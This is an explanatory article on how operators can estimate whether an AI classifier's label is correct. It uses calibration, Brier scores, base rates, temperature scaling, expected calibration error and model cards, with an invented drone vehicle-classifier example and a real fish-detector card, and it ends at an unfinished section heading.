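# Judging the probability that an AI classifier is right: what model cards, local performance and training data can tell an operator

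## What the operator has to estimate

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a set of classes. Dermatology apps use classifiers to tell melanomas from harmless moles, lenders use them to predict who will repay a loan, and armed forces use them to pick out vehicles in aerial images. Often the output goes to a person, the operator, who must act on it or pass it on.

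In an invented example, a small drone films a road, and a classifier labels each vehicle as a military truck or as one of several civilian types. A box appears around one vehicle on the operator's screen with the text "military truck, 0.90". The image is too coarse for the operator to check the label by eye, and the commander is waiting for a report. The operator has to judge how likely the label is to be correct, and the 0.90 looks like that probability.

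### The score, and what it leaves open

The 0.90 is the classifier's score, a number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to its label. Whether it is a true probability depends on model calibration, the agreement between scores and outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, 90% of the labels it scores at 0.90 are correct. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) give the example of a miscalibrated weather model that predicts a 90% chance of rain on a set of days, only 70% of which turn out wet. They add that a model is also miscalibrated if it rains more often than predicted.

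An operator can misread even a good score. *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a War on the Rocks essay by a US military pilot and a data engineer, imagines a soldier whose drone reports three men ahead with a 59% chance of being hostile. One soldier will read that as a coin toss and another as a certainty. The essay recommends teaching soldiers probability, so they understand that 41 in 100 such groups will not be hostile. This is sound advice if the model is calibrated, but if it isn't, even a soldier who understands probability perfectly will be relying on the wrong number.

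A classifier's accuracy, the share of its labels that are correct, is separate from how closely its scores match outcomes. When Nizri and colleagues corrected the scores of a neural network that forecast rain, its accuracy barely changed (79.5% before, 79.7% after), but the average gap between score and outcome fell from about 9 percentage points to less than 1.

Accuracy on a test set also does not carry over automatically to the road under the drone. Much depends on the base rate, which is how common a class is among the inputs the classifier receives. Suppose the classifier recognises 90 of every 100 military trucks, and mistakes 10 of every 100 other vehicles for military trucks. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 90% of its "military truck" labels are right. On a road where only 69 of every 1,000 vehicles are military trucks, the same classifier finds 62 of them but also puts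 the label on 93 civilian vehicles, so only 40% of those labels are right. The commander wants to know the label's predictive value, which is the probability that it is correct at a given base rate.

### Putting a figure on the operator's error

Operators, like models, can be well or badly calibrated. Operator calibration is the agreement between outcomes and the probabilities that the operator states: of the labels to which the operator gives 0.40, 40% should prove correct. A standard measure of the error in such statements is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

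$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of labels, p<sub>i</sub> is the operator's stated probability that label i is correct, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the label proves correct and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

The formula comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that gave forecasters no reason to misstate what they thought. His original version adds up the squared errors for every class, including both rain and no rain, so with two classes it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figures below.

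Suppose the classifier scores 100 labels at 0.90, and a patrol later checks the vehicles and finds that 40 of the labels were right.

| What the operator states | Squared error on the 40 correct labels | Squared error on the 60 wrong labels | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 every time | 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 | 60 × 0.81 = 48.6 | 0.49 |
| 0.40 every time | 40 × 0.36 = 14.4 | 60 × 0.16 = 9.6 | 0.24 |

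The model's accuracy on these labels is 40% in both cases. All of the improvement is in the operator.

An operator who ignores the screen and states 0.50 every time scores 0.25 whatever the patrol finds, which is better than the score of the operator who repeated the 0.90. The operator does not need to hit 0.40 exactly, though. For anyone who states the same number every time, the excess over 0.24 is the square of that number's distance from 0.40, so a guess of 0.50 adds only 0.01 and a guess of 0.90 adds 0.25. Brier showed more generally that a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best to state the event's frequency.

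An operator who states 0.40 every time is honest but doesn't tell the commander which labels to believe. Resolution is how well the stated probabilities separate right labels from wrong ones, and an operator who never varies the number has none. Suppose that 50 of the labels came from open road, where 35 were right, and 50 from a village, where 5 were right. An operator who knows this and states 0.70 for the road and 0.10 for the village is still perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score drops to 0.15. A later section splits the score into components to separate gains in calibration from gains in resolution.

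Better estimates may also lead to better decisions. Suppose the unit's rule is to report a truck as confirmed at 0.70 or above, and otherwise to send the drone lower for a second look. The operator who states 0.90 files 100 reports, 60 of them false, while the operator who states 0.40 orders 100 second looks, which use time and battery power but don't put nonexistent trucks on the map.

This benefit depends on having something better to do with a doubtful label. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. For multiple-choice questions, people then also chose an answer themselves. The models are now old: GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o for a separate set of short-answer questions. When the wording of the explanations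 matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to do better. When they departed from the model's answer in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. An operator is in a stronger position only with some way to check the label, such as a drone with battery left.

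### Trust and reliance are different quantities

Much of the research on people and automated aids measures trust, a person's attitude towards the system, usually by questionnaire. Other studies record reliance, which is what the person does with the system's advice, such as accepting or overriding it. The distinction comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. For example, an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on.

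Lee and See's examples show why researchers in that field don't simply want more trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See call the first failure misuse and the second disuse. They use calibration to mean a match between trust and what the automation can do. This is similar to operator calibration, but trust is an attitude, so we cannot compute a Brier score from it.

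In the truck example, the operator's trust can rise while their judgment becomes less accurate. Suppose the operator starts out sceptical and gives each of the 100 labels a probability of 0.60, for a Brier score of 0.28. The contractor then visits with a polished demonstration. The operator now likes the system, accepts its labels more often and states 0.90, and the Brier score worsens to 0.49.

Steyvers and colleagues found a milder version of this in experiments that varied the length of language models' explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer received more confidence than an incorrect one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of the model's confidence, where guessing would give 0.50. People already tended to overrate the models on the multiple-choice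 questions, so the added confidence was unhelpful.

More recent work by Nizri and colleagues points the same way. They showed people a neural network's raw scores, calibrated scores, or scores shifted to offset the human tendency to underweight high probabilities and overweight low ones. For example, if people treat 90% as 80%, the system displays 90% when its estimate is 80%. Reported trust did not differ between the versions, but people's decisions followed the shifted scores most closely. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have missed the effect, and a measure of reliance would have favoured scores that are wrong at face value. Shifting the scores may well be a good way to design a display, but people's reliance on them doesn't show whether they know how often the system is right.

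People answering questionnaires also may not keep these ideas apart. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each judged 15 outputs from a skin-lesion classifier. For each output, they were asked how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was, and they struggled to distinguish the three. An answer to a trust question may therefore reflect perceived accuracy to an unknown degree. It seems better to ask for the probability directly and score it.

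### "Justified confidence" in the defence discussion

Defence institutions faced the same problem in procuring and testing AI. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which reported in 2021, asked for AI systems that people could field with "justified confidence". NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* takes the phrase from an international standard for systems and software, which defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence and requires stronger grounds when people depend more heavily on a system. The commission's question for users was how much confidence in the machine is enough in a given circumstance. To answer it, an operator first has to know how much confidence the evidence supports.

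The US National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarises the talks at a three-day workshop they held for the Army in September 2022. The speakers did not share one definition of justified confidence. Jennie Hwang, who co-chaired the planning committee, described it as a combination of six components, from hardware and data to human integration. That definition is more useful to a programme manager than to an operator judging a single detection. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, came closer to what an operator needs with "well-calibrated trust". In his account, testers know where a system fails, training and the interface pass that knowledge to operators, and operators then use the system only in suitable settings.

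Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a talk on methods that output a set of possible labels with a guarantee that the set contains the true one, say, 95% of the time. He pointed out that this guarantee is an average. It can hold even if the sets never contain the true label for a group that makes up less than 5% of cases. Accuracy is also an average, so a classifier can be right 95% of the time overall and still be wrong about every vehicle under camouflage netting.

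Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented a study in which her team left the AI unchanged but gave people a better picture of the information behind its suggestions. Task performance improved, and people became better at noticing when the AI was mistaken. They also trusted its capabilities less, so a project that included increasing trust among its goals would have had to count this result as a partial failure. The proceedings give the direction of these effects but not their size, so they support only limited conclusions.

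The defence discussion has since moved on to systems that draft plans and predict what an enemy will do. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is a poor basis for trusting such systems, since a failed plan may still have been the best one available. He accepts reliability as a basis for trusting classifiers that identify enemy vehicles, because operators can at least in principle check whether an identification was correct. The Brier score requires this check, because without a patrol or some other way to find out what the vehicle was, the operator has no y to put in the formula.

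### The question, stated precisely

To test whether information about a classifier helps operators judge how likely its labels are to be right, researchers can hold the model and its outputs fixed, vary what the operators are told, and measure the error of the probabilities they state. For instance, two groups of operators could see the same images, labels and scores, while only one group also receives a record of how the classifier had performed on that road. If that group has a lower Brier score, the record improved its estimates, since nothing else differed. If the developers retrained the model or adjusted its scores halfway through, it would be unclear whether the operators or the classifier had improved.

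Few experiments fit this description exactly, but *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) comes close. In that experiment, 300 novices practised judging whether images of white blood cells showed cancer, alongside a classifier that was 94% accurate for every group. Some saw its original, overly cautious scores, some saw corrected scores that were well calibrated, and some saw only labels. In a later test without the classifier, only the people who had seen the cautious scores had become better calibrated, even though the corrected scores described the classifier better. However, the experiment changed the scores themselves, and it measured how well people judged cells on their own, whereas the operator with the drone has to judge the classifier.

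Three kinds of information could help with that. The first is a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended use, test results, data and limitations. The operator might learn from it that the developers tested the truck classifier only in daylight. The second is local performance, which is measured on cases from the environment where the operator uses the model, such as the 40 correct labels out of 100. The third is information about the training data, meaning which images the model learned from and how good their labels were.

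*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical analyst who would need the third kind. A neural network labels an enemy vehicle, and an explanation of the output shows that the network relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst doubts the label because the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles. Later the enemy introduces a pattern that appears nowhere in the training images. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it now receives. In the scenario, the model flags its uncertainty about the vehicle with the new pattern. A classifier that outputs only "military truck, 0.90" gives no such warning, so the operator would have to know what was in the training set to recognise the shift.

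## Checking what the model's score means

The 0.90 on the operator's screen comes from softmax, a formula that most neural network classifiers use as their last step. Softmax makes the score look like a probability, but checking whether predictions scored 0.90 are right about 90% of the time requires comparing them with actual outcomes.

### From logits to a score

A neural network classifier turns an image into one number for each class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. Softmax converts them into scores in two steps. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, so that every result is positive, and then divides each result by the total, so that they add up to 1. With K classes and logits z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>K</sub>, the score for class k is

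$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the truck classifier has only three classes, and an image produces logits of 3.0 for military truck, 0.5 for civilian lorry and −0.5 for bus. Raising e to each logit gives 20.1, 1.6 and 0.6, which total 22.3. Dividing each by the total gives scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

Any three logits would give positive numbers that add up to 1, even logits from an untrained network. Whether a score of 0.90 means a 90% probability depends on how the network learned. During training, developers adjust the network to reduce a penalty called the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the true class. The penalty is 0.105 when that score is 0.90, 0.010 when it is 0.99, and 2.303 when it is 0.10. With unlimited data, the penalty is lowest when the scores equal the true probabilities, so in theory training should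 produce calibrated scores.

In practice, training data are limited, and a large network can learn to label nearly all its training images correctly. After that, the penalty falls further only if the scores rise. The network then also gives high scores to new images, some of which it mislabels. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the share of wrong labels on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the penalty on the test images rose because the scores had become less accurate.

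### Reading a reliability diagram

To check the scores, developers need images that the classifier did not train on and whose true classes they know. They sort the classifier's labels into bins by score, then calculate the average score and the share of correct labels in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share correct (vertical) against the average score (horizontal). If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, meaning labels are right less often than their scores suggest, and points above it show underconfidence.

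Suppose the developers of the truck classifier test an early version on 1,000 vehicles:

| Scores in the bin | Number of labels | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

All three points lie below the diagonal. An operator with this table could treat a score in the top bin as a probability of roughly 0.84, at least for images like those in the test. The table also gives the number of labels per bin. The diagram leaves this out, so a point based on five labels looks as reliable as one based on 500.

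### Expected calibration error and what it hides

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of labels in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

M is the number of bins, N is the total number of labels and n<sub>m</sub> is the number of labels in bin m. Of the labels in bin m, acc<sub>m</sub> is the share that are correct and conf<sub>m</sub> is their average score. For the early truck classifier, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.10. The gap of about 9 percentage points that Nizri and colleagues removed from their rain forecaster was an ECE.

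The ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose 100 labels have a score of 0.80 and 90 of them are right, while another 100 have a score of 0.90 and 80 of them are right. In a single bin, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each score, the ECE is 0.10. Narrower bins reduce this cancelling, but they hold fewer labels, so chance affects the accuracy in each bin more. Guo's team used 15 bins of equal width, while other researchers use bins with equal numbers of labels, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

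A low ECE can also hide large errors in subgroups. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A standard correction reduced its ECE from 20.67% to 1.65%. But when they sorted the corrected predictions by the person's age instead of by score, the average gap between score and accuracy was 9.59%, and at the worst age it was about 23%. The network was overconfident for people between 35 and 65 and underconfident for everyone else, and these errors cancelled out in the ECE. Kelly and Smyth also proved that a two-class model can have an ECE of zero and still have an average gap of 25 percentage points when its predictions are sorted by some other variable.

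Correcting the scores separately for different age ranges brought the gap by age down to 2.11% and left the ECE unchanged. For the truck classifier, the variable might be altitude or time of day rather than age. The developers can make the same correction only for conditions they recorded.

### Temperature scaling, step by step

Developers can often repair a score without retraining the network. The most common method is temperature scaling, which Guo's team introduced for this purpose in 2017:

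1. Set aside labelled images that the network did not train on, and record its logits for each one.
2. Divide all the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, and apply softmax as before.
3. Find the value of T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on these images.
4. Fix T at that value and use it for every new image.

With only two classes, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.197, and this number, the log-odds, is the difference between the two logits. Dividing it by a temperature of 2 gives 1.099, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 and a score of 0.75. The label is still "military truck", because dividing both logits by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger. In the three-class example above, the same temperature lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.68.

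A temperature above 1 lowers the scores of an overconfident model, and one below 1 raises the scores of an underconfident model. For example, with two classes and T = 0.5, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.99. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to correct scores after training. It also describes an older, related method, Platt scaling, which rescales the log-odds and adds a constant to them. A later section uses such a constant to correct for a changed base rate.

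In the two-class case, temperature scaling changes every score of 0.90 to the same new score, such as 0.75. The new score is closer to the share of those labels that are right, so calibration improves. Resolution hardly changes, because the operator still can't tell which of those labels are wrong.

The correction is also only as good as the labels it relies on. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the standard methods assume one correct label for each case. Suppose five annotators look at a blurred vehicle, three call it a military truck, and the developers record "military truck" as the truth. If the developers fit the temperature to many such images, a score of 0.90 means that the classifier agrees with the majority of annotators about 90% of the time, and the majority may be wrong about the vehicle.

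### How well calibrated are models now?

For years the usual advice was to assume that neural networks are overconfident. This advice comes largely from Guo and colleagues, who compared a five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average score was far above its accuracy, with an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling cut this to 1.26%. It reduced the ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations of model and dataset they tried, and in the other the ECE was already below 1%. Larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, though the researchers did not claim to have shown the cause.

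Newer image classifiers can be underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer designs and three older ones on ImageNet, a benchmark of web photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer designs were more accurate but underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these calibration errors to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. An operator who lowered ConvNeXt's scores on the assumption that all neural networks are overconfident would have made its calibration worse.

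They then degraded the images with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. As severity rose, the older models became more overconfident, while the newer models' ECE fell. Much of this apparent robustness came from two errors cancelling out. Distribution shift tends to push scores up relative to accuracy, and the newer models started with scores that were too low. Correcting those low scores beforehand stops the errors from cancelling. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer models, by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and by 0.034 at the fifth.

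The ImageNet pattern also did not hold for four sets of medical images, where the type of network mattered more than its generation. Both old and new convolutional networks, which analyze an image starting from small patches, were better calibrated than transformers. It seems unwise to use a classifier's age to guess the direction of its error.

The closest evidence to the drone example comes from satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that convert an image into a list of numbers on which developers can train a small classifier. Some had learned from satellite or aerial images and most of the others from everyday photographs. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, the two groups were equally well calibrated in clear conditions, with an ECE of about 0.02. Under simulated cloud at the third level of severity,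 the encoders that had learned from overhead images were more overconfident than the others, and their ECE rose to 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the others.

Temperature scaling on clear images did not prevent this. Guo's team assumed that the images used to fit the temperature come from the same distribution as the images the model is later used on, and cloud breaks that assumption. A more elaborate method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues also searched 152 papers that introduced models of this kind and found no measurements of calibration, so a buyer may have to ask for a reliability diagram.

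Scores from models that match images to text need even more care. CLIP, a widely used example, can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), the raw similarities produce nearly uniform probabilities, so the model is badly underconfident until someone rescales them. Conventional classifiers tend to be somewhat overconfident under distribution shift. A score of 0.60 could therefore understate one system's chance of being right and overstate another's.

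A language model used as a classifier can produce an internal score, derived from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and a stated score, such as "I am 90% sure". *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the two in two small models that take both images and text, using degraded images. The internal score carried information about errors that the stated score lacked. Temperature scaling did not help because, according to the paper, it cannot create a signal where there is none. Two small models are weak evidence about language models in general, but an operator should at least find out which kind of score is on the screen.

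Results for text look better when developers train a language model for one narrow task. Kelly and Smyth used BERT, an older language model, to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. It was right 98% of the time, with an ECE of 1.93%. Even after correction, it remained overconfident about very short reviews.

### What people do with scores

Even a perfectly calibrated score helps only if people use it well. Four studies tested this, but none asked participants to estimate the probability that the model was right. They recorded choices, ratings or participants' confidence in their own answers, so they give only indirect evidence about operator calibration.

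People respond to scores. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant made 40 predictions and could keep their own answer or use the model's each time. Half of them saw the model's score, in the form "correct 9 times out of 10". The researchers had checked that the scores matched outcomes well and chose cases evenly across the range of scores.

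Participants who saw the model's scores relied on it more when the score was above 80%, while those who didn't relied on it about equally at every level. The scores therefore helped people decide which predictions to accept, but their final answers were no more accurate. The model was right 75% of the time and the participants alone 65%, and both struggled with the same cases. When the score was low, people's own answers were no better than the model's, and when it was high, they mostly agreed with the model already. With only nine people in each of eight conditions, the study could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.

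A larger experiment did find a benefit from showing uncertainty. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) split 445 people into three groups, which received no AI help, a prediction, or a prediction with a display of its uncertainty. The tasks were to judge incomes, credit risks and students' grades. The prediction alone raised accuracy substantially, and the uncertainty display added a little more (p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). Only 7 of the 148 people with the uncertainty display and 2 of the 150 with the prediction alone beat the AI.

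The uncertainty display also strengthened the link between people's accuracy and their confidence, which they rated from 1 to 5. Marusich and colleagues call this confidence calibration, but it is closer to resolution in the Brier score analysis, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular probability. A second experiment, with 600 people, found no meaningful difference between four displays, which showed either a single value or a range, as a needle or as dots.

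The researchers used the true answers to make sure the uncertainty information was good before they showed it to anyone, and they warn that their method is not meant for real use. The experiments therefore show what people can do with high-quality uncertainty information, which an operator may not have.

Nizri and colleagues compared good scores with worse ones. In their rain experiment, 30 people saw each version of the forecasts for 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In a second experiment, 35 people per version decided whether to approve loans. Calibration also lowered the loan model's ECE from 0.06 to 0.01, but in both experiments the correlation between scores and decisions barely changed. It rose clearly only with the shifted scores described earlier.

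The shift reverses a formula from prospect theory, a model of how people judge risks. With the researchers' setting for US participants, the formula implies that the screen would have to show about 0.97 for people to act as if the probability were 0.90. This may suit someone who only has to make a decision, such as whether to cancel a picnic. But the operator in the drone example also has to report a probability to the commander, and reporting 0.97 would overstate it.

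People are poor at noticing when scores are wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people decide whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Everyone received advice that was right 70% of the time, but the average score shown with it was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 29% of the people shown the low scores recognised that the scores were too low, and 26% of those shown the high scores recognised that the scores were too high.

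In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 new participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each practice photograph, they also told participants whether they had been right, and at the end how accurate the AI had been. About three quarters of those shown miscalibrated scores now identified the problem. The table shows what people in both experiments did on the 30 photographs that followed.

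| Average score (advice always 70% accurate) | Adopted advice, not told | Adopted advice, told | Accuracy gain, not told | Accuracy gain, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who were warned that the AI was overconfident discounted its advice too much. They followed it less often than people who saw well-calibrated scores, although the advice was equally good. They also reported less trust in the accuracy of its predictions, although that accuracy had not changed. The warning made them less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice, and their accuracy gain was not significantly larger.

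The wording of the warning may have contributed to the overshoot. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap in the experiment was 10. Participants saw the AI's overall accuracy over only ten photographs and had no rule for converting a score into a probability. An operator who hears only that "the scores run high" is in much the same position. A statement such as "labels scored above 0.90 were right 84% of the time in testing" gives the operator a number to use. Li's team did not test a statement of this kind, so it is unknown whether one would have prevented the overshoot.

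### What a score cannot show

Suppose the developers fitted a temperature and the final version of the truck classifier has a reliability diagram on the diagonal, so 90% of its test labels with a score of 0.90 were correct. The operator still doesn't know whether the vehicle on the screen resembles the vehicles in that test.

A softmax score doesn't show how well an image matched any class, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 3.0, 0.5 and −0.5 produce a score of 0.90, and so do logits of −7.0, −9.5 and −10.5, even though the second image matched every class far less well. The scores also add up to 1 even when the vehicle belongs to none of the classes, so a combine harvester on the road will receive one of the three labels, possibly with a high score. Temperature scaling doesn't help, since it applies the same T to every image.

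The operator also cannot rely on low scores to flag unfamiliar images. Lehmann and colleagues tested a safeguard that withholds labels with low scores. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15, but the scores stayed so high that the rule withheld almost no labels.

A later section covers other measures of how familiar an image is, along with the training data. An operator also cannot tell from the score alone that military trucks are rarer on this road than in the test set. In the patrol's check, the screen had shown 0.90 both on the open road and in the village, so the score did not distinguish the two places.

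## Using a model card to judge the model's competence

The operator can check the model card to see whether the developers tested the classifier on vehicles like the one on the screen.

### What a model card contains

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The nine sections of their template cover the model, its intended use, factors that may affect its performance, the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations and caveats. They asked developers to report results separately for different groups and conditions, because a good average can hide very poor performance in some of them.

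Many developers now write simpler cards. On Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, the card is a text file stored alongside the model. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) list its usual sections in *What's documented in AI?*: training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to get started. They also note that these cards, unlike scientific papers, go through no equivalent of peer review. A card is the developer's own account of the model, so an operator should look for test results and give little weight to general assurances.

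Six items bear directly on the probability that a label is right. Reading them in the order below makes sense because a model used far outside its intended setting may behave nothing like it did in testing. The entries come from an invented card for the truck classifier.

| Item | Entry on the card | Use to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Vehicles on roads, filmed in daylight by a drone below 120 metres | A flight at dusk or at 300 metres is outside the tested range |
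| Test population and base rate | 1,000 vehicles at two army training areas, 500 of them military trucks | Military trucks are much rarer on the road, so more of the "military truck" labels will be wrong |
| Error rates by class and condition | Finds 450 of 500 military trucks; mistakes 40 of 150 civilian lorries and 10 of 350 other vehicles for military trucks | Traffic with many lorries will produce many false labels |
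| Calibration results | Labels scored around 0.90 were right 90% of the time | The score is a fair starting point for vehicles like those in the test |
| Decision threshold | The display hides labels scored below 0.50 | The error rates hold only at this setting |
| Version and date | Version 2.1, tested in March 2026 | The operator can compare this with the version on the drone |

The breakdown by class can matter as much as the overall error rate. The classifier mistakes 50 of the 500 civilian vehicles (10%) for military trucks, but the rate is 27% for lorries and 3% for all other civilian vehicles. On the road in the first section, where 69 of every 1,000 vehicles were military trucks, 40% of the "military truck" labels were right. That share would fall to 20% if all the civilian vehicles on the road were lorries, and rise to 70% if none were. An operator who knows that farm lorries use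 the road all day has good reason to doubt the label, but can estimate how likely it is to be wrong only if the card lists lorries separately.

The same goes for conditions such as altitude, weather and time of day, which the card should also list separately.

Calibration results are most useful as a reliability diagram or the table behind it. They should describe the scores the operator sees. If the developers applied temperature scaling after measuring calibration, the diagram on the card is out of date.

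A model's error rates depend on its threshold. With a higher threshold, the model gives fewer false labels but misses more real trucks. If the unit's technician has changed the threshold to reduce clutter on the screen, the error rates on the card no longer apply. They may not apply after an update either, because retraining can change the model's errors without changing its name.

### Working through a real card

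*Model Card*, a one-page guide for people who publish models, uses a real fish detector as its example. The detector draws a box around each object it classifies as a fish in an underwater photograph and gives each box a score. According to the sample card, it has a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.861 on the validation images at a threshold of 0.25.

Precision is the share of boxes that contain a fish, so it is the predictive value of a box in those images. Recall is the share of fish that the detector finds. If the validation images contained 1,000 fish, these figures would mean about 861 correct boxes, 139 missed fish, and 112 boxes around something else, such as coral or rock.

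The card therefore supports only the claim that a box picked at random from the validation images, with the threshold at 0.25, has a 0.885 probability of containing a fish. This figure may be slightly too high for new photographs of the same kind. Developers often use validation images to choose between versions of a model, which favours the version that happened to do well on them, and the sample card mentions no separate test set.

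The card also has a summary for non-specialists, which is less precise than the figures. According to the summary, the detector finds about 8 out of every 10 fish, although a recall of 0.861 is closer to 9. It describes mistakes about coral and rocks as occasional, although roughly one box in nine is wrong. The technical part also gives a mean average precision of 0.937, which combines precision over the whole range of recall. This figure is useful for comparing detectors, but it isn't the probability that a particular box is right.

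The precision of 0.885 would not hold in waters with a different density of fish. Suppose a survey team takes the detector to a reef with a tenth as many fish and photographs the same amount of coral and rock. If the detector works as before, it puts about 86 boxes on fish and still puts about 112 on the background, so only 43% of its boxes are right. Where fish are denser than in the validation images, precision would rise above 0.885.

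Recall does not depend on density in this way, because it is calculated only from real fish, although murky water could still lower it. The most useful addition to the card would be the number of false boxes per 100 photographs, which would let the team redo the calculation for its own reef. The sample card gives neither this number nor the number of fish in the validation images. The model's Hugging Face page, *yolo11-fish-detector-grayscale* by akridge, links to a dataset of greyscale fish images. A user could count the fish there after checking that the dataset includes the validation images.

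Precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, is also easy to confuse with recall, the share of real fish that the detector finds. In another example, *Model Card* converts a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.84 into 22 false positives and 16 misses per 100 predictions. The false positive figure is correct, but the 16 misses are per 100 real fish. In sparse waters, 100 predictions might include only 30 real fish, and the detector would have missed about 6 others.

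The sample card also gives some indirect information about the scores. Raising the threshold towards 0.8 increases precision to only about 0.90, while recall falls by an amount shown only in a graph. Suppose it falls to 0.60. Of every 1,000 fish, the detector then finds 600, and it draws 67 false boxes. The boxes lost, which scored between 0.25 and 0.8, must have included 261 fish and 45 false alarms, so about 85% of them were right. An operator who took a score of 0.50 to mean a 50% chance of being right would have underrated most of these boxes. This result depends on the invented recall, but anyone with the full graph could repeat the calculation with the real figure.

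The guide recommends that users always validate a model on some of their own data, since changes in lighting, water clarity or other conditions can shift the best threshold. It also lists situations in which a model may fail, which an operator can check for without any arithmetic. These include low light, a camera tilted by more than 45 degrees, and kinds of object missing from the training images.

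### How complete cards are

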